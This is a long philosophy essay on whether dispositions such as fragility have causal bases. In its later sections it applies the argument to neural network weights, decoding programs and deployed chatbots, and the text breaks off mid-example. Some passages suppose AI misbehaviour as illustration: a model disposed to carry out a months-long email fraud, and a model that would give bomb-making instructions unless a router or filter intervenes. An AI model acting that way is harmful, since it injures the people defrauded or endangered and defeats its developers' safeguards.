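Packing material around a glass absorbs the shock of a blow. It is a mask rather than a fink, because it leaves the glass itself unchanged. The molecular bonds are still there, and most people would say the glass is still fragile. Yet it wouldn't break if something knocked it, because the padding is still in place in the closest worlds where that happens. Step 4 therefore implies that the padded glass isn't fragile, even though fragility is the usual reason for packing a glass.

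Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple conditional against such cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they say that the padded glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, but is disposed to break when struck *in the absence of padding*, and that the corresponding conditional is true. Choi deals with finks the same way, by adding their absence to the stimulus. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* objects that it is hard to see how anyone could list everything that might interfere. A general phrase in place of the list would amount to "nothing stops the glass from being fragile", which uses fragility to define fragility.

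This objection is strong against a definition of "fragile" but weaker against the 1982 argument, which needs only a true premise about fragile things. We can see the padding round this glass, so we can ask what would happen if someone took it off and knocked the glass. If the glass would break, the rest of the argument can start from there. But it isn't enough to say that the glass would break unless something prevented it, because that would also be true of a steel cup, and there might be no breaking for a basis to explain.

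David Manley and Ryan Wasserman connect dispositions to what would happen in a different way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a glass is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of all possible cases of striking. These cases vary in the force of the blow, the padding and everything else that affects the outcome. A padded glass is fragile because it would break in plenty of other cases. The encyclopedia expresses doubt that proportions among infinitely many cases make sense, but the proposal would suit the 1982 argument quite well, since each lawful case in which the glass breaks would need an operative condition. But the glass might break because of a scratch in some cases and a bubble in others, so we could no longer assume that one property explains them all.

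### Lewis's reformed analysis

Lewis tries to repair the conditional by building the causal basis into it. Slightly simplified, his analysis says that a thing is disposed to give response *r* to stimulus *s* if and only if it has an intrinsic property B that meets this condition:

if the thing underwent *s* and kept B for long enough, then *s* and its having B would together be a complete cause of *r*, as far as the thing's intrinsic properties are concerned.

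The sorcerer's glass is fragile by this test. Its property B is the bonding between its molecules. The sorcerer would destroy the bonding if something struck the glass, but the test concerns what would happen if the glass were struck and kept its bonding, and then it would break. The test also gives the right answer for the dead wire, which has no suitable property until the electro-fink provides one.

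The requirement of a *complete* cause deals with a subtler case. Suppose a glass breaks when struck only if it has both a scratch and a certain internal strain. One such glass has the scratch but not the strain, which a device would add as soon as something struck it. The scratch would then be a cause of the breaking, and the glass would keep it throughout. But the untouched glass doesn't seem fragile, because it lacks the strain. Lewis's analysis doesn't count it as fragile either, since the scratch isn't the glass's whole contribution to the breaking.

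If we replace step 1 with this analysis, the conclusion follows without determinism or the closest worlds. Calling A fragile now means that A has an intrinsic property that, together with a blow, would cause A to break, and that property is a causal basis. But philosophers who think that some dispositions have no basis still have no reason to accept the conclusion, because they will reject the analysis for those dispositions.

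Lewis openly assumes the causal thesis. He says that Prior and colleagues have argued for it convincingly, and asks readers to assume it too or set aside dispositions without a basis. The circularity is therefore a problem for anyone who uses his analysis to prove the thesis, which he wasn't trying to do. He also assumes more than Prior and colleagues claimed in 1982, because he requires the basis to be intrinsic.

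Lewis's reasons for that requirement do not depend on determinism. The sorcerer's glass is an exact duplicate of the other glasses from its production line, and so far the sorcerer has only watched it. It is hard to believe that the sorcerer's intentions alone make it less fragile than the others. Lewis also describes Willie, a weak pacifist who is dangerous to mess with because he has a very big brother who is neither weak nor a pacifist. Lewis insists that the disposition that protects Willie belongs to the brother, since the property that would hurt an attacker is the brother's.

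Lewis accepts the awkward consequence that if negative charge turned out to involve the state of a surrounding aether, electrons would not be disposed to repel one another. Most physicists would probably prefer to say that electrons do have this disposition, and that we had discovered what it depends on.

Masks are also a problem for Lewis. A padded glass would keep its bonds when struck and still not break, so on his analysis it isn't disposed to break when struck. He prefers to say it is disposed to break when struck without padding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is hard to reconcile with his principle that exact duplicates have the same dispositions, because an unpadded duplicate surely is disposed to break when struck. Busck Gundersen (2017) assesses a range of ways to protect the analysis from masks and similar cases, and concludes that some fail and the rest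 threaten to make Lewis's additions to the simple conditional redundant.

### Extrinsic and noncausal dispositions

McKitrick rejects the principle that dispositions are intrinsic. Her example of a vulnerable object that a new fortress makes safe is harder to explain away than the case of Willie. Lewis could assign Willie's disposition to Willie's brother, but there is nothing else to which he could obviously assign an unwalled town's vulnerability.

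Contessa (2012), whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as a critic of the 1982 definition, also discusses extrinsic dispositions. An extrinsic disposition may still have a largely intrinsic basis. For example, a key loses its power to open a certain door when a locksmith changes the lock, even though the key itself stays the same, so that power is extrinsic. But when the key did open the door, it contributed its shape, which is an intrinsic property.

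The encyclopedia names Hauska as a critic of the 1982 argument, but he accepts its conclusion that all dispositions have causal bases. He is willing to consider extrinsic bases, but warns that deleting the word "intrinsic" from Lewis's analysis may attribute dispositions to too many objects. A pebble lying against a tripwire would set off an explosion if kicked, but few of us would call the pebble explosive. Hauska mentions two possible responses. We could accept that such an object has the disposition, though a bizarre and useless one, or we could restrict which extrinsic properties or, more probably, which stimuli count.

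Nolan (2015), in *Noncausal Dispositions*, attacks a different assumption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he criticises the 1982 definition for presupposing that a disposition's stimulus always causes its manifestation. A possible illustration is a woman who becomes a widow the moment her husband dies, however far away he is, without his death acting on her through any process. If she was disposed to become a widow on his death, no property of hers could combine with the death to *cause* the change. Many people will deny that this is a disposition. A defender can also restrict the causal thesis to dispositions whose stimulus does cause the manifestation, which still covers fragility, solubility and nearly every other standard example.

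The most recent proposal, in Ferreira Ruiz and Hundertmark's *What are the Causal Bases of Dispositions?* (2024), changes the definition of a basis by requiring it to play two roles. It must be a possible cause of the manifestation, and it must ground the disposition, meaning that the object has the disposition in virtue of having the basis. A blow can cause a glass to break, but the glass isn't fragile in virtue of the blow, so the blow isn't part of the basis. The bonding between the molecules plays both roles. On this definition, a basis can be extrinsic, and it can be another disposition.

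At best, steps 1 to 5 of the 1982 argument show that something would cause A to break in a world where something knocks it. They don't identify anything in virtue of which A is fragile now. If Ferreira Ruiz and Hundertmark are right about what a basis requires, the argument establishes only the causal half of it, and only if the breaking has a cause.

### Three premises that would repair the argument

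To repair the argument, we first need a conditional that finks and masks don't refute. It is enough that if A is fragile, there is a lawful case in which something knocks A, nothing interferes, and A breaks. We can then add three premises about that case:

- Causation: the breaking has an operative sufficient condition.
- Contribution: this condition includes at least one property that belongs to A itself, and not only to the knock or the surroundings.
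- Persistence: A has this property now, while nothing is knocking it, and keeps it through the knock for as long as it takes to do its part.

If all three premises are true, A has a property now that would help cause it to break. This property, together with any outside factors that we don't count as part of the stimulus, is a causal basis. For a probabilistic disposition, the premise about causation must be that some condition is causally sufficient for the *chance* of breaking. The other two premises stay the same.

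Each premise is weaker than the principle it replaces. Causation requires only the manifestations of dispositions to have causes, not every event. Contribution requires A to supply part of the cause but allows the surroundings to supply the rest, whereas Lewis requires A to have a wholly intrinsic basis. Persistence requires only one property to remain when something knocks A, and everything else about A may change. It also allows for finks, because we consider a case where no fink removes the property.

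The argument assumes that the breaking has an operative sufficient condition. This assumption does not require determinism, the view that the past and the laws fix everything that happens.

We can test the added premises for ordinary objects. If we knock a glass and a steel cup equally hard in the same place and only the glass breaks, the surroundings can't explain the difference, so something about the glass must. If we examine the glass beforehand, find a deep scratch, and see the crack start from it, we have evidence that the relevant property was there before the knock. But no such test can show that the premises hold in every possible world, including the world of the two clocks. The repaired argument therefore supports the causal thesis only for objects that satisfy the premises. Even for those objects, as McKitrick points out, it doesn't show that the property that helps to break the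 glass is anything other than its fragility.

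## Whether a disposition can be its own basis or have none

The 1982 definition of a causal basis allows glass A's fragility to be its own basis, provided that the fragility helps cause A to break. The causal thesis would then be true of A, but it would add nothing to the statement that A is fragile.

McKitrick thinks a disposition could be its own basis without causing itself, because it would have to explain only its manifestation. It also wouldn't have to be the only basis, since another property of the object might help to produce the manifestation.

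A disposition is bare if it has no causal basis distinct from itself. The causal thesis is still true of a bare disposition that is its own basis, but it is false if a bare disposition has no basis at all. Prior and colleagues therefore need the distinctness thesis, that a disposition is never identical with its basis, to claim that every disposition has a basis distinct from itself.

To rule out uninformative bases, McKitrick counts two properties as distinct only if having one doesn't entail having the other. Being a fragile glass is a different property from being fragile, since eggshells are fragile too, but it entails being fragile, and we would learn nothing from being told that a glass broke because it was a fragile glass. Prior and colleagues argue only that the disposition and its basis are not identical. Even if they are right, some dispositions might have only uninformative bases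 of this kind, and McKitrick would count those dispositions as bare.

Some philosophers want to rule out bare dispositions by definition, saying that to have a disposition is to have some other property that would cause the manifestation. McKitrick asks us to imagine a nearly complete list of an object's properties and their effects. Nothing on the list helps to produce a certain response, yet the object gives that response whenever the stimulus occurs. It would be natural to say that the object is disposed to respond this way, however puzzling we found it. Even if someone refused to call this a disposition, we would still want to know whether such objects can exist.

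### Different bases in different objects

Prior and colleagues begin their argument that a disposition is distinct from its causal basis by noting that different fragile objects have different bases. Suppose the basis is molecular bonding α in one object and crystalline structure β in another. If fragility were identical to both α and β, then α and β would be the same property, which they are not.

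The main target is Armstrong, who identifies each disposition with its basis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reasons that a disposition is by definition the property that plays a certain causal role, such as making things break when struck. Scientists find that the bonding plays this role, so the disposition is the bonding. This identification works well if only one property plays the role. If two properties do, Armstrong must choose between them or say that "fragility" stands for one property in glasses and another in eggshells.

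McKitrick replies that a disposition could be identical with its basis in some objects and not in others. Fragility might be bare in one object, and so be its own basis there, while the basis in other objects is α or β. This is consistent because it doesn't identify fragility with α or β. Her reply doesn't rescue Armstrong's view, but it shows that the argument is too weak to exclude bare dispositions. The argument establishes that fragility isn't the bonding, but leaves open whether fragility itself is ever operative.

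Another way to resist the argument is to identify fragility with the disjunctive property of having either α or β. Lewis objects that such a property is too disjunctive to cause anything. McKitrick thinks this depends on the case, so the solution might work for some dispositions but not others. Many chemicals with different structures relieve pain, but they all bind to the same receptors in the brain, and we reasonably group them as opiates. Provocativeness is less promising. If an animal attacks things that are red, things that oscillate and things that smell of blood, it is hard to believe that "red or oscillating or smelling of blood" is a property that belongs in a causal law.

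### Rigid designation

Armstrong might hope for a disposition that has the same basis in every actual object. Prior and colleagues have a further argument that covers this case. It uses Saul Kripke's idea of a rigid designator, a term that refers to the same thing in every possible world where that thing exists. "Jane Austen" is rigid because it still refers to her when we discuss a world in which she never wrote anything. "The author of *Emma*" isn't rigid, because it refers to somebody else in a world where somebody else wrote the book.

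Suppose that everything fragile in our world has bonding α.

1. "Fragility" and "bonding α" are both rigid designators.
2. So if fragility is bonding α, it is bonding α in every world where they exist.
3. It is contingent which property is the basis of fragility, so in some worlds there are fragile things without α.
4. In those worlds, fragility is not α.
5. So fragility is not α in our world either.

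Armstrong says that the identity is contingent, so a different property might have played the role and would then have been fragility. To maintain this, he has to deny step 1 and treat "fragility" like "the author of *Emma*". But then, when we imagine a fragile vase in another world, we may not be attributing to it the property we call fragility here. That is awkward, because fragile objects in the two worlds seem to have something in common.

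McKitrick attacks step 3. Even if α might not have been the basis of fragility, it doesn't follow that anything could be fragile without having α. Suppose, for example, that negative charge is a disposition and is its own basis in our world, but that in another world particles are negatively charged because of some complicated structure. Then charge could have had a different basis. But no particle in any world has negative charge without having negative charge, so we can't conclude that charge and its actual basis are different properties.

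This is a good reply for charge, but it doesn't help much with ordinary dispositions. Eggshells are fragile and don't have the bonding of a wine glass, so we don't have to infer that something could be fragile without that bonding. Step 3 therefore holds for fragility without the inference that McKitrick rejects. She has shown only that the argument can't be extended to every possible disposition.

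### Swamping

Prior and colleagues also describe a case to show that fragility can't be the same property as its basis, bonding α. All fragile things might have α, while some things with α also have an internal structure S that "swamps" its effect and prevents them from being fragile.

A sheet of toughened glass, for example, may have the same chemical bonds and the same scratch as a fragile sheet, but it isn't fragile in the same way. The manufacturer heats the sheet and cools its surface quickly, which leaves the surface under compression. The compression holds small scratches closed, so the sheet survives blows that would break an ordinary one.

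McKitrick suggests that S might only mask the disposition, as internal supports do, in which case the object has both the basis and the disposition. This is plausible for removable supports but not for toughened glass, which most people would say is no longer fragile.

Her other reply is better. A causal basis must, together with the stimulus, suffice for the manifestation. If an object can have α, receive the blow and survive because of S, then α doesn't suffice, and the full basis is α together with the absence of S. The toughened sheet has S, so it lacks both the full basis and the fragility. It is therefore not a case of an object that has the basis without the disposition.

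A bare disposition is even harder to swamp. If an object's fragility is its own basis, adding a material that makes the object as tough as steel removes the basis along with the fragility.

A different example would support Prior and colleagues better if the laws of nature could have been different. If the invented law had a threshold of 2,000 instead of 1,000, glass A would survive the 80-newton knock with its scratch unchanged, so it would lack the disposition but keep everything else it has now. Philosophers who think that properties necessarily confer the causal powers they do will reject this example, because they deny that the same property could fall under a different law.

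### Mumford's identity of instances

Stephen Mumford accepts that fragility in general isn't identical with any one kind of bonding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that each *instance* of a disposition is identical with an instance of its basis. This glass's fragility is its bonding, and that eggshell's fragility is its structure. Because these are different instances of fragility, his view doesn't falsely imply that the glass's bonding and the eggshell's structure are the same.

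Prior (1985) objected that if an instance of one property can be identical to an instance of a different property, it is unclear what an instance of a property is. According to the encyclopedia, the argument from rigid designation may also apply to instances. If this glass could have been fragile with some other bonding, its fragility and its bonding would seem to be two things.

McKitrick raises a further difficulty with an example adapted from Stephen Yablo. A crude scale tips whenever a parcel weighs more than 20 pounds, and someone puts a 21-pound parcel on it. On a view like Mumford's, the parcel's weighing 21 pounds is the same instance as its weighing over 20 pounds. By the same reasoning, it is also the same instance as its weighing less than 30 pounds. If instances are what cause things, the parcel tipped the scale by weighing less than 30 pounds, which is absurd. We could say that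 the instance tipped the scale because it was an instance of weighing over 20 pounds, not because it was an instance of weighing less than 30. But then we still have to explain which *property* mattered, even after appealing to instances.

### Whether the disposition does any work

Prior and Jackson later held that a disposition, as distinct from its basis, is the second-order property of having some property that plays the right causal role. Having proof of age is similar. A customer can have it by having either a passport or a driving licence, so having proof of age is not the same as having a passport.

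On this account, it is natural to think that the basis does all the causal work. The barman serves the customer because he has seen the passport, and "having some proof or other" seems to add nothing. Prior and colleagues had already reached this conclusion in 1982, in what they call the impotence thesis. They derived it from the causal thesis and the distinctness thesis, with the help of a principle that excludes competing causes:

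1. Every disposition has a causal basis.
2. The basis is not identical with the disposition.
3. Together with the stimulus, the basis is sufficient to cause the manifestation.
4. If some properties are sufficient to cause an effect, no other property helps to cause it.
5. So the disposition doesn't help to cause its manifestation.

When a glass breaks, the bonding and the blow already account for the breaking, and "there is nothing left for any other properties of the object to do" (p. 255). Prior and colleagues say that fragility isn't operative, though they don't deny that it is *sufficient* for the breaking in these circumstances. They assume that an effect can't have two operative sufficient conditions.

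Step 4 seems plausible because we don't expect there to be two independent causes every time a glass breaks. If two bullets had each been enough to kill a man, we would think this an unusual coincidence, and it would be bizarre if every death were like that. McKitrick answers that such coincidences involve two *events*, whereas a disposition and its basis are two properties of one object in one event, and it is neither strange nor rare for several such properties to be relevant.

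The parcel's weighing 21 pounds was enough to tip the scale, so step 4 implies that its weighing over 20 pounds did nothing. But the scale tips exactly when a parcel weighs over 20 pounds, so it seems much better to say that both properties helped to tip it.

McKitrick also considers a cape that provokes a bull. The cape reflects light in a certain way, so it has a particular shade of crimson, so it is crimson, so it is red, so it is coloured. If only one of these properties can be operative, it is hard to see what would determine which one. If we chose the most fundamental property, nearly everything we observe would be causally impotent. The molecular bonding in a glass would have no more effect than the fragility, because the particles that make up the molecules would already be sufficient for the breaking. Prior and colleagues could hardly accept that, since they take the bonding to be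 operative.

McKitrick can reject step 4 without saying that every property of the parcel was operative. She still wants to exclude weighing less than 30 pounds. We might try to do this by asking whether the scale would have tipped if the parcel had lacked a given property. It would not have tipped if the parcel had weighed 20 pounds or less, but it would have tipped if the parcel had weighed 30 pounds or more. Fragility also passes this test, since A would not have broken if it had not been fragile.

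The test wrongly counts some properties as operative. In an example from Ned Block that McKitrick retells, a metal rod heats up and sets off a bomb. The rod's thermal and electrical conductivity always increase together, so the bomb would not have exploded if the electrical conductivity had not increased, but only the thermal conductivity helped to set it off. McKitrick admits that she has no complete account of what makes a property operative. Until someone has one, we can't prove that fragility helps to break glasses, but the parcel example is a strong reason to reject the principle that was meant to show it doesn't.

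Jonathan Schaffer (2003), whose argument the encyclopedia summarises, holds that it is not unusual for an effect to have several sufficient causes. When a big round rock breaks a window, either hemisphere of the rock would have been enough. The same is true whenever a cause is larger than it needs to be. This undermines Prior and colleagues' general assumption that such cases are unusual. Their own case is somewhat different, though, and closer to the parcel example, because a glass's fragility and bonding, unlike the rock's hemispheres, are not separate parts of the object.

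As McKitrick says, whether one thing causes another doesn't depend on the words we choose for them. This answers a simpler objection to dispositions as causes, which is that "fragile things tend to break when struck" is true more or less by definition, and a definition isn't a causal connection. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is also true by definition, but the cause of the fire still caused it.

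Whether dispositions can be bare depends partly on whether they can be causally operative. If they can, the definition of a causal basis allows a disposition to be its own basis. Prior and colleagues can't use the impotence thesis to rule this out, because their argument for that thesis relies on the distinctness thesis. They also leave open whether a basis can itself be a disposition. If it can, some dispositions are operative in producing the manifestations of others, and we would need an explanation of why none could be operative in producing its own.

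### Charge and spin

The examples of bare dispositions so far have been imaginary, but some philosophers think physics has found real ones. Every electron has negative charge, and it is hard to say what negative charge is without mentioning that a particle with it would repel other negative particles and attract positive ones. McKitrick doubts that particles could have negative charge without being disposed to repel one another. If they could not, charge seems to be a disposition. Spin, which affects how a particle moves through certain magnetic fields, is another apparent example.

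We explain a glass's fragility by its molecules, and we can explain many dispositions of a molecule by its atoms. This kind of explanation seems to end with electrons, which behave in experiments like points without internal structure. George Molnar argued from this that electrons have no parts whose properties could be a basis for their charge or spin, and that these dispositions are therefore bare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most powerful version of the argument is Mumford's in *The Ungrounded Argument* (2006).

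If charge is bare, Prior and colleagues have to give up at least one of their theses. If charge helps to cause two electrons to repel each other, then it is its own causal basis, and the distinctness and impotence theses are both false. If it doesn't, then charge has no causal basis, since no other property can be the basis of a bare disposition, and the causal thesis is false.

Williams (2009), in *The ungrounded argument is unfounded*, replies to Mumford. According to the encyclopedia, he argues that Mumford moves too quickly from the claim that electrons have no parts to the claim that their dispositions have no basis. An electron without parts may still have categorical properties as a whole, and its charge may depend on those. A uniform ball would have a shape even if it had no parts, so a property doesn't have to be an arrangement of smaller things.

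Mumford's side can answer that physicists describe an electron by its charge, spin and mass, mention no such categorical properties, and seem to need nothing else. Williams thinks this is because physicists can study particles only by bombarding them and seeing how they react, so they will find only dispositions even if the particles also have categorical properties.

Williams is right that a lack of parts doesn't prove a lack of categorical properties. But his explanation of why physicists never find them also means that no experiment gives us evidence for them. His reasons for believing in them are metaphysical, and are unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts they exist. Many defenders of categorical properties say that a property's nature is independent of what it makes things do. Their critics can't make sense of such a nature, about which we can say almost nothing except that it differs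 from others.

Prior and colleagues also need more than Williams's suggestion that our electrons may have a hidden categorical property, because their theses cover every *possible* disposition. Every electron in every possible world would have to have such a property, or some other basis distinct from its charge. But it is difficult to find a contradiction in the idea of an electron that repels other electrons and has no further property that explains why.

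### Smith and Stoljar's argument

Michael Smith and Daniel Stoljar (1998) claim to have found something close to a contradiction in the idea of a bare disposition. Their argument, as McKitrick presents it, begins with the connection between dispositions and conditionals. A dry sugar cube is soluble, so it would dissolve if someone put it in water. Although neither the wetting nor the dissolving has happened, we would normally say that the conditional is true because of the molecules in the cube and how water acts on them. We couldn't say this if the cube's solubility were bare.

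Consider our world and two others:

- In our world, the cube stays dry and doesn't dissolve.
- In world V, someone puts the cube in water and it dissolves.
- In world W, someone puts the cube in water and it doesn't dissolve.

For the conditional to be true, our world must be more similar to V than to W. With ordinary solubility, the cube's chemical structure and the laws of nature explain this. But with bare solubility, no categorical fact about the worlds would make V more similar to ours, so the similarity would itself be bare. Smith and Stoljar think this is impossible, because how similar two things are must depend on what each is like in itself.

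McKitrick questions whether bare dispositions lead to this result. The argument works only if, by definition, something is soluble if and only if it would dissolve in the closest worlds where it is in water. Many philosophers reject such definitions because of finks and masks. And even if nothing further made it true that the cube is soluble, something might still make true a statement that follows from it by definition. In an example she takes from Gareth Evans, astronomers introduce "Neptune" as a name for whatever disturbs the orbit of Uranus, so "Neptune is what disturbs Uranus" follows from "Neptune is Neptune". Nothing in particular has to make "Neptune is Neptune" true, but many facts about the solar system make it true that Neptune disturbs Uranus.

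She prefers the more direct answer of accepting the bare similarity. Our world and V are alike in that the cube is soluble in both. If solubility can be bare, this is a real similarity between the two worlds, even if no categorical property lies behind it. Smith and Stoljar could insist that similarity between worlds must come from non-dispositional properties, but that is very nearly what they were trying to prove.

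A related objection is that every truth needs something in the world to make it true. The defender of bare dispositions can reply that the cube's being soluble makes the conditional true. This would not satisfy Armstrong, who wants a truth-maker that doesn't consist in what the cube would do. But he would have to show that dispositions can't be truth-makers, and that doesn't follow from the principle that every truth needs one.

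I find no contradiction in the idea of a bare disposition here, but it would leave us with less of an explanation. We can say why an ordinary sugar cube would dissolve, but if its solubility were bare, we could say only that it would. People who accept this for electrons may reasonably be less willing to accept it for sugar.

### Objects with parts

Even if electrons have bare dispositions, the fragility of a glass need not be bare. Suppose every particle in the glass has only dispositions, with no categorical properties behind them. The particles are still arranged in a certain way, with bonds of a certain strength and a scratch of a certain depth. This arrangement and the particles' dispositions together explain why the glass would break if struck. Eggshells are fragile without that arrangement, so the explanation doesn't just restate that the glass is fragile.

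Sometimes the parts provide a less satisfying explanation. A balloon rubbed on a jumper may repel another because both have surplus electrons. This tells us something about the balloon, and we could test it by removing the surplus. But it explains the balloon's disposition to repel by the electrons' disposition to repel, and if the electrons' disposition is bare, we can't explain it any further.

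McKitrick's strict sense of "distinct" creates another complication if, as the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker holds, properties have their causal powers essentially. Having A's structure would then entail being fragile, so the two would not be distinct in her sense, and A's fragility would count as bare. She accepts that this may seem counter-intuitive. The classification would make no difference to an engineer, who could still find the scratch, polish it out and test whether the glass had become stronger.

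A large composite object might, in some strange world, have a bare disposition that no fact about its parts could explain. McKitrick defends that possibility, but she says fragility doesn't look like a good candidate. The argument from physics gives us no reason to think fragility is bare, because it depends on electrons having no parts. A glass has parts that we know a good deal about, and so does a computer that runs a neural network.

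## The argument restated for a trained network

Engineers designed the chips and the program that run a neural network, and anyone with access to the computer can read every weight. The weights and the architecture (the way the layers connect) determine how the network turns inputs into outputs, as Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026).

A network's rule for turning inputs into outputs doesn't by itself prove that the network's dispositions have causal bases, because the rule is a piece of mathematics and a causal basis has to help cause something. To apply the repaired argument, we need a physical object, and we have to check three premises about it. Something must cause the manifestation (causation), the object must supply part of that cause (contribution), and it must already have that part before the stimulus arrives (persistence). Prior and colleagues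 argued from examples like fragility, and nobody seems to have published a version of their argument for trained networks, so the application to networks is a reconstruction.

### Three bearers

A tourist office in Lyon puts the instruction "Always answer in French" before each conversation with its chatbot. As a result, the chatbot answers every question in French, even when the visitor writes in English. The chatbot is disposed to answer in French, but "the chatbot" could refer to three different things.

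It could refer to the *weights* together with the architecture. These turn a sequence of tokens into a score for every token in the vocabulary. They are disposed to give French words high scores if the input includes the office's instruction. They don't favour French in general, since a bakery in Leeds that rents the same weights gets English answers.

It could also refer to the *model with its decoding program*, which turns text into text. The decoding program includes the tokeniser (which cuts text into tokens), the temperature, and the rule for choosing each token. Given the instruction and an English question, the model with this program writes a French answer.

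Finally, it could refer to the *deployed system*, which also includes the instruction and often a memory, filters and tools such as web search. The stimulus is then just the visitor's question. Only the deployed system is disposed to answer in French whatever the visitor asks.

Giannotti discusses a similar case in *Is There a Metaphysically Robust Distinction Between Natural and Artificial Dispositions?*, a chapter of *Artificial Dispositions*. A lock with a card reader opens a door for your card because the card is on its list of registered cards. An exact duplicate of the lock with a different list wouldn't open for you, so the disposition seems extrinsic to the lock. Giannotti replies that the lock may be only a part of the thing that has the disposition. If the bearer is the whole access system, including the door and the list, the disposition may well be intrinsic. The tourist office's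 instruction plays the same role as the list.

This solution is almost too convenient, because we could keep enlarging the bearer until it included everything relevant. Philosophers who study model evaluation have sensibly suggested limiting this by counting a feature as part of the model to the extent that it stays the same in every test. The tourist office never changes its instruction, so for the office the instruction is part of the chatbot, but for the company that rents the weights to thousands of customers it is part of the circumstances. Both views are reasonable, but it is a mistake to draw conclusions about the weights alone from observing the deployed system.

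Numbers don't cause anything, so "the weights" must mean a physical copy of them. Coates, in *Powerful Qualities, Phenomenal Properties, and AI*, explains that designers build physical systems in which the steps of an algorithm are dispositions to move from one physical state to another. These dispositions determine the ones we observe, such as the chess computer Deep Blue's disposition to make appropriate moves. A copy of the weights on a disk computes nothing by itself, just as a key opens a door only if it meets the right lock. We can include loading the copy onto a computer in the stimulus, or treat the loaded computer as the bearer of the disposition. The second option is simpler, so from here on "the weights" means a copy on a computer that is ready to run it.

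### Checking the premises for fixed weights

Suppose nobody has ever asked a certain model whether Lyon has a submarine museum. If someone did, the model would give "No" a higher score than any other token. The question is the stimulus, and the top score for "No" is the manifestation.

The conditional that starts the argument causes less trouble for a network than for a glass, because a sequence of tokens is exact, whereas a knock can vary in force. We need only one case, consistent with the laws of nature, in which someone enters those tokens, nothing interferes with the computer, and "No" gets the highest score.

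Causation holds because a physical process connects the question to the scores. A computer has a mechanism at every step, unlike the world of the two clocks, where the second clock struck after the first although no mechanism linked them. The memory holds each weight as a pattern of charge, the circuits respond to that pattern, and their response changes the voltages that reach other circuits. The question, the stored weights and the working circuits are together sufficient for the scores. If the computer's results vary between runs, which we would have to measure, these three are together sufficient for the chance of each result.

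The weights are also operative, unlike the green tint of a brittle glass. An engineer can change one weight, leave everything else in the computer alone, and see the scores change. This test gives better evidence than we had for Ned Block's metal rod, where electrical conductivity seemed relevant only because it always rose with thermal conductivity.

We can check whether the weights contribute to the scores by comparing two networks, much as we compared a glass with a steel cup. If we replace the trained weights with random ones and enter the same question on the same computer, the scores become meaningless. Only the weights have changed, so they must be part of the cause.

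How much the weights contribute depends on the prompt. If a user asks the model to repeat the word "submarine", the word comes from the prompt, and the weights supply a general disposition to copy. If a user asks who wrote *Emma*, the prompt doesn't contain the answer, so the name "Jane Austen" has to come from the weights. The premise is true in both cases because it requires only that the weights contribute something.

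The prompt may therefore be more than a trigger. Giannotti describes a rival account on which several dispositions always act together. On this account, salt dissolves because it is soluble and because water has the power to dissolve it, and neither simply sets off the other. Networks fit this account well because the prompt stays in the text while the model writes its answer, and it affects the scores for every new token.

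Persistence holds because ordinary use doesn't change the weights, so in the closest worlds where someone asks about the submarine museum, the computer has the same weights as in ours. The diamond broke glass C only by first making a scratch that weakened it, but a prompt makes no comparable change to the weights. We can check this by comparing copies of the weights from before and after the question. We can also repeat the test as often as we like, which isn't possible with a glass that has broken.

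The activations can't be the basis of a disposition that nobody has triggered, since the computer produces them only when a prompt arrives. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, draws a similar distinction for attitudes such as beliefs and desires. A sleeping person can still believe that Paris is the capital of France, and that belief is dispositional. Someone who is actively judging that France has won more medals than Australia has an occurrent attitude. Chalmers says that a network would encode its dispositional attitudes in the weights and its occurrent ones in the activations. He recognises that whether AI systems have beliefs is controversial, and suggests broader notions that could apply even to a thermostat, which represents the temperature and has the goal of changing it.

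His division is a good rough guide, but it doesn't cover everything a chatbot is disposed to do in the middle of a conversation. If a visitor writes that her name is Ana, the chatbot is from then on disposed to answer "Ana" if she asks what her name is. It has this disposition even if she never asks. Her message doesn't change the weights, so they are only part of the disposition's basis. The rest is the stored text of the conversation and any activations the computer keeps to avoid recomputing them.

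Most of this carries over to the model together with its decoding program, whose settings also stay the same from one prompt to the next. But if the program draws tokens at random, the disposition to print a given token is probabilistic. If only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are about 0.88 and 0.12. The weights, the prompt and the temperature fix these probabilities but not which token appears, and Prior and colleagues require no more than this for a probabilistic disposition. In practice, most computers take their "random" numbers from a deterministic program that always produces the same series from the same starting number, called the seed. If we include the seed in the stimulus, the disposition becomes surefire.

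### Memory, further training and routing

Persistence is less secure for deployed systems, because a question can change the system that answers it.

Many chatbots keep notes about their users in a file. When a question arrives, a search program looks for relevant notes and adds them to the prompt. Suppose the tourist office's file says Ana is allergic to nuts. Before she asks anything, the prompt doesn't mention nuts, and with that prompt the model would recommend praline tart. But when she asks about desserts, the search program adds the note, and the model recommends sorbet. The search program works like the electro-fink on its ordinary cycle.

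A memory can also interfere with repeated tests. If the system makes a note of the first question, the note may affect its answer when the tester repeats the question word for word. The tester would then have tested two slightly different systems once each.

Further training changes the weights, but usually too slowly to act as a fink, since a model will have given a harmful answer long before its developer can train it not to. However, some manifestations take a long time. Suppose a model that controls a company's email account is disposed to carry out a fraud over three months, and the developer retrains it after one month. Like Lewis's circuit-breakers, the retraining stops the process before it is complete, although the original weights were disposed to complete it.

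Some services use a router, a program that decides which of several models will answer. Suppose model A handles most messages, but the router sends any message about explosives to model B. If asked how to make a bomb, A would give instructions and B would refuse. While nobody is asking about explosives, A is the model in place. But if someone did ask, the router would replace A with B, so the service would not give the instructions. This is like the live wire that goes dead when a conductor touches it.

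A filter that deletes A's answer before the user sees it is closer to the padding around a glass, since A still receives the question and writes the instructions.

In each of these cases the disposition has a causal basis, and an engineer could explain it by pointing to the file, the retrained weights or the router. The difficulty arises when we attribute a disposition to one part of a system and then test the whole. If the bearer is model A, sending it the question about explosives directly will show that it has the dangerous disposition. If the bearer is the whole service, it lacks that disposition, and the router is part of the basis of its disposition to refuse. Either way, persistence is true as long as the relevant part stays the same until it has had its effect, so it is false of a system that rewrites that part during the test.

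### A network with one unit

Even when all three premises are true, they don't show that the basis is different from the disposition. A very small network makes this question easier to examine. Its single unit applies the function max(0, z), usually called ReLU, to its total. The network computes

f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x − 1).

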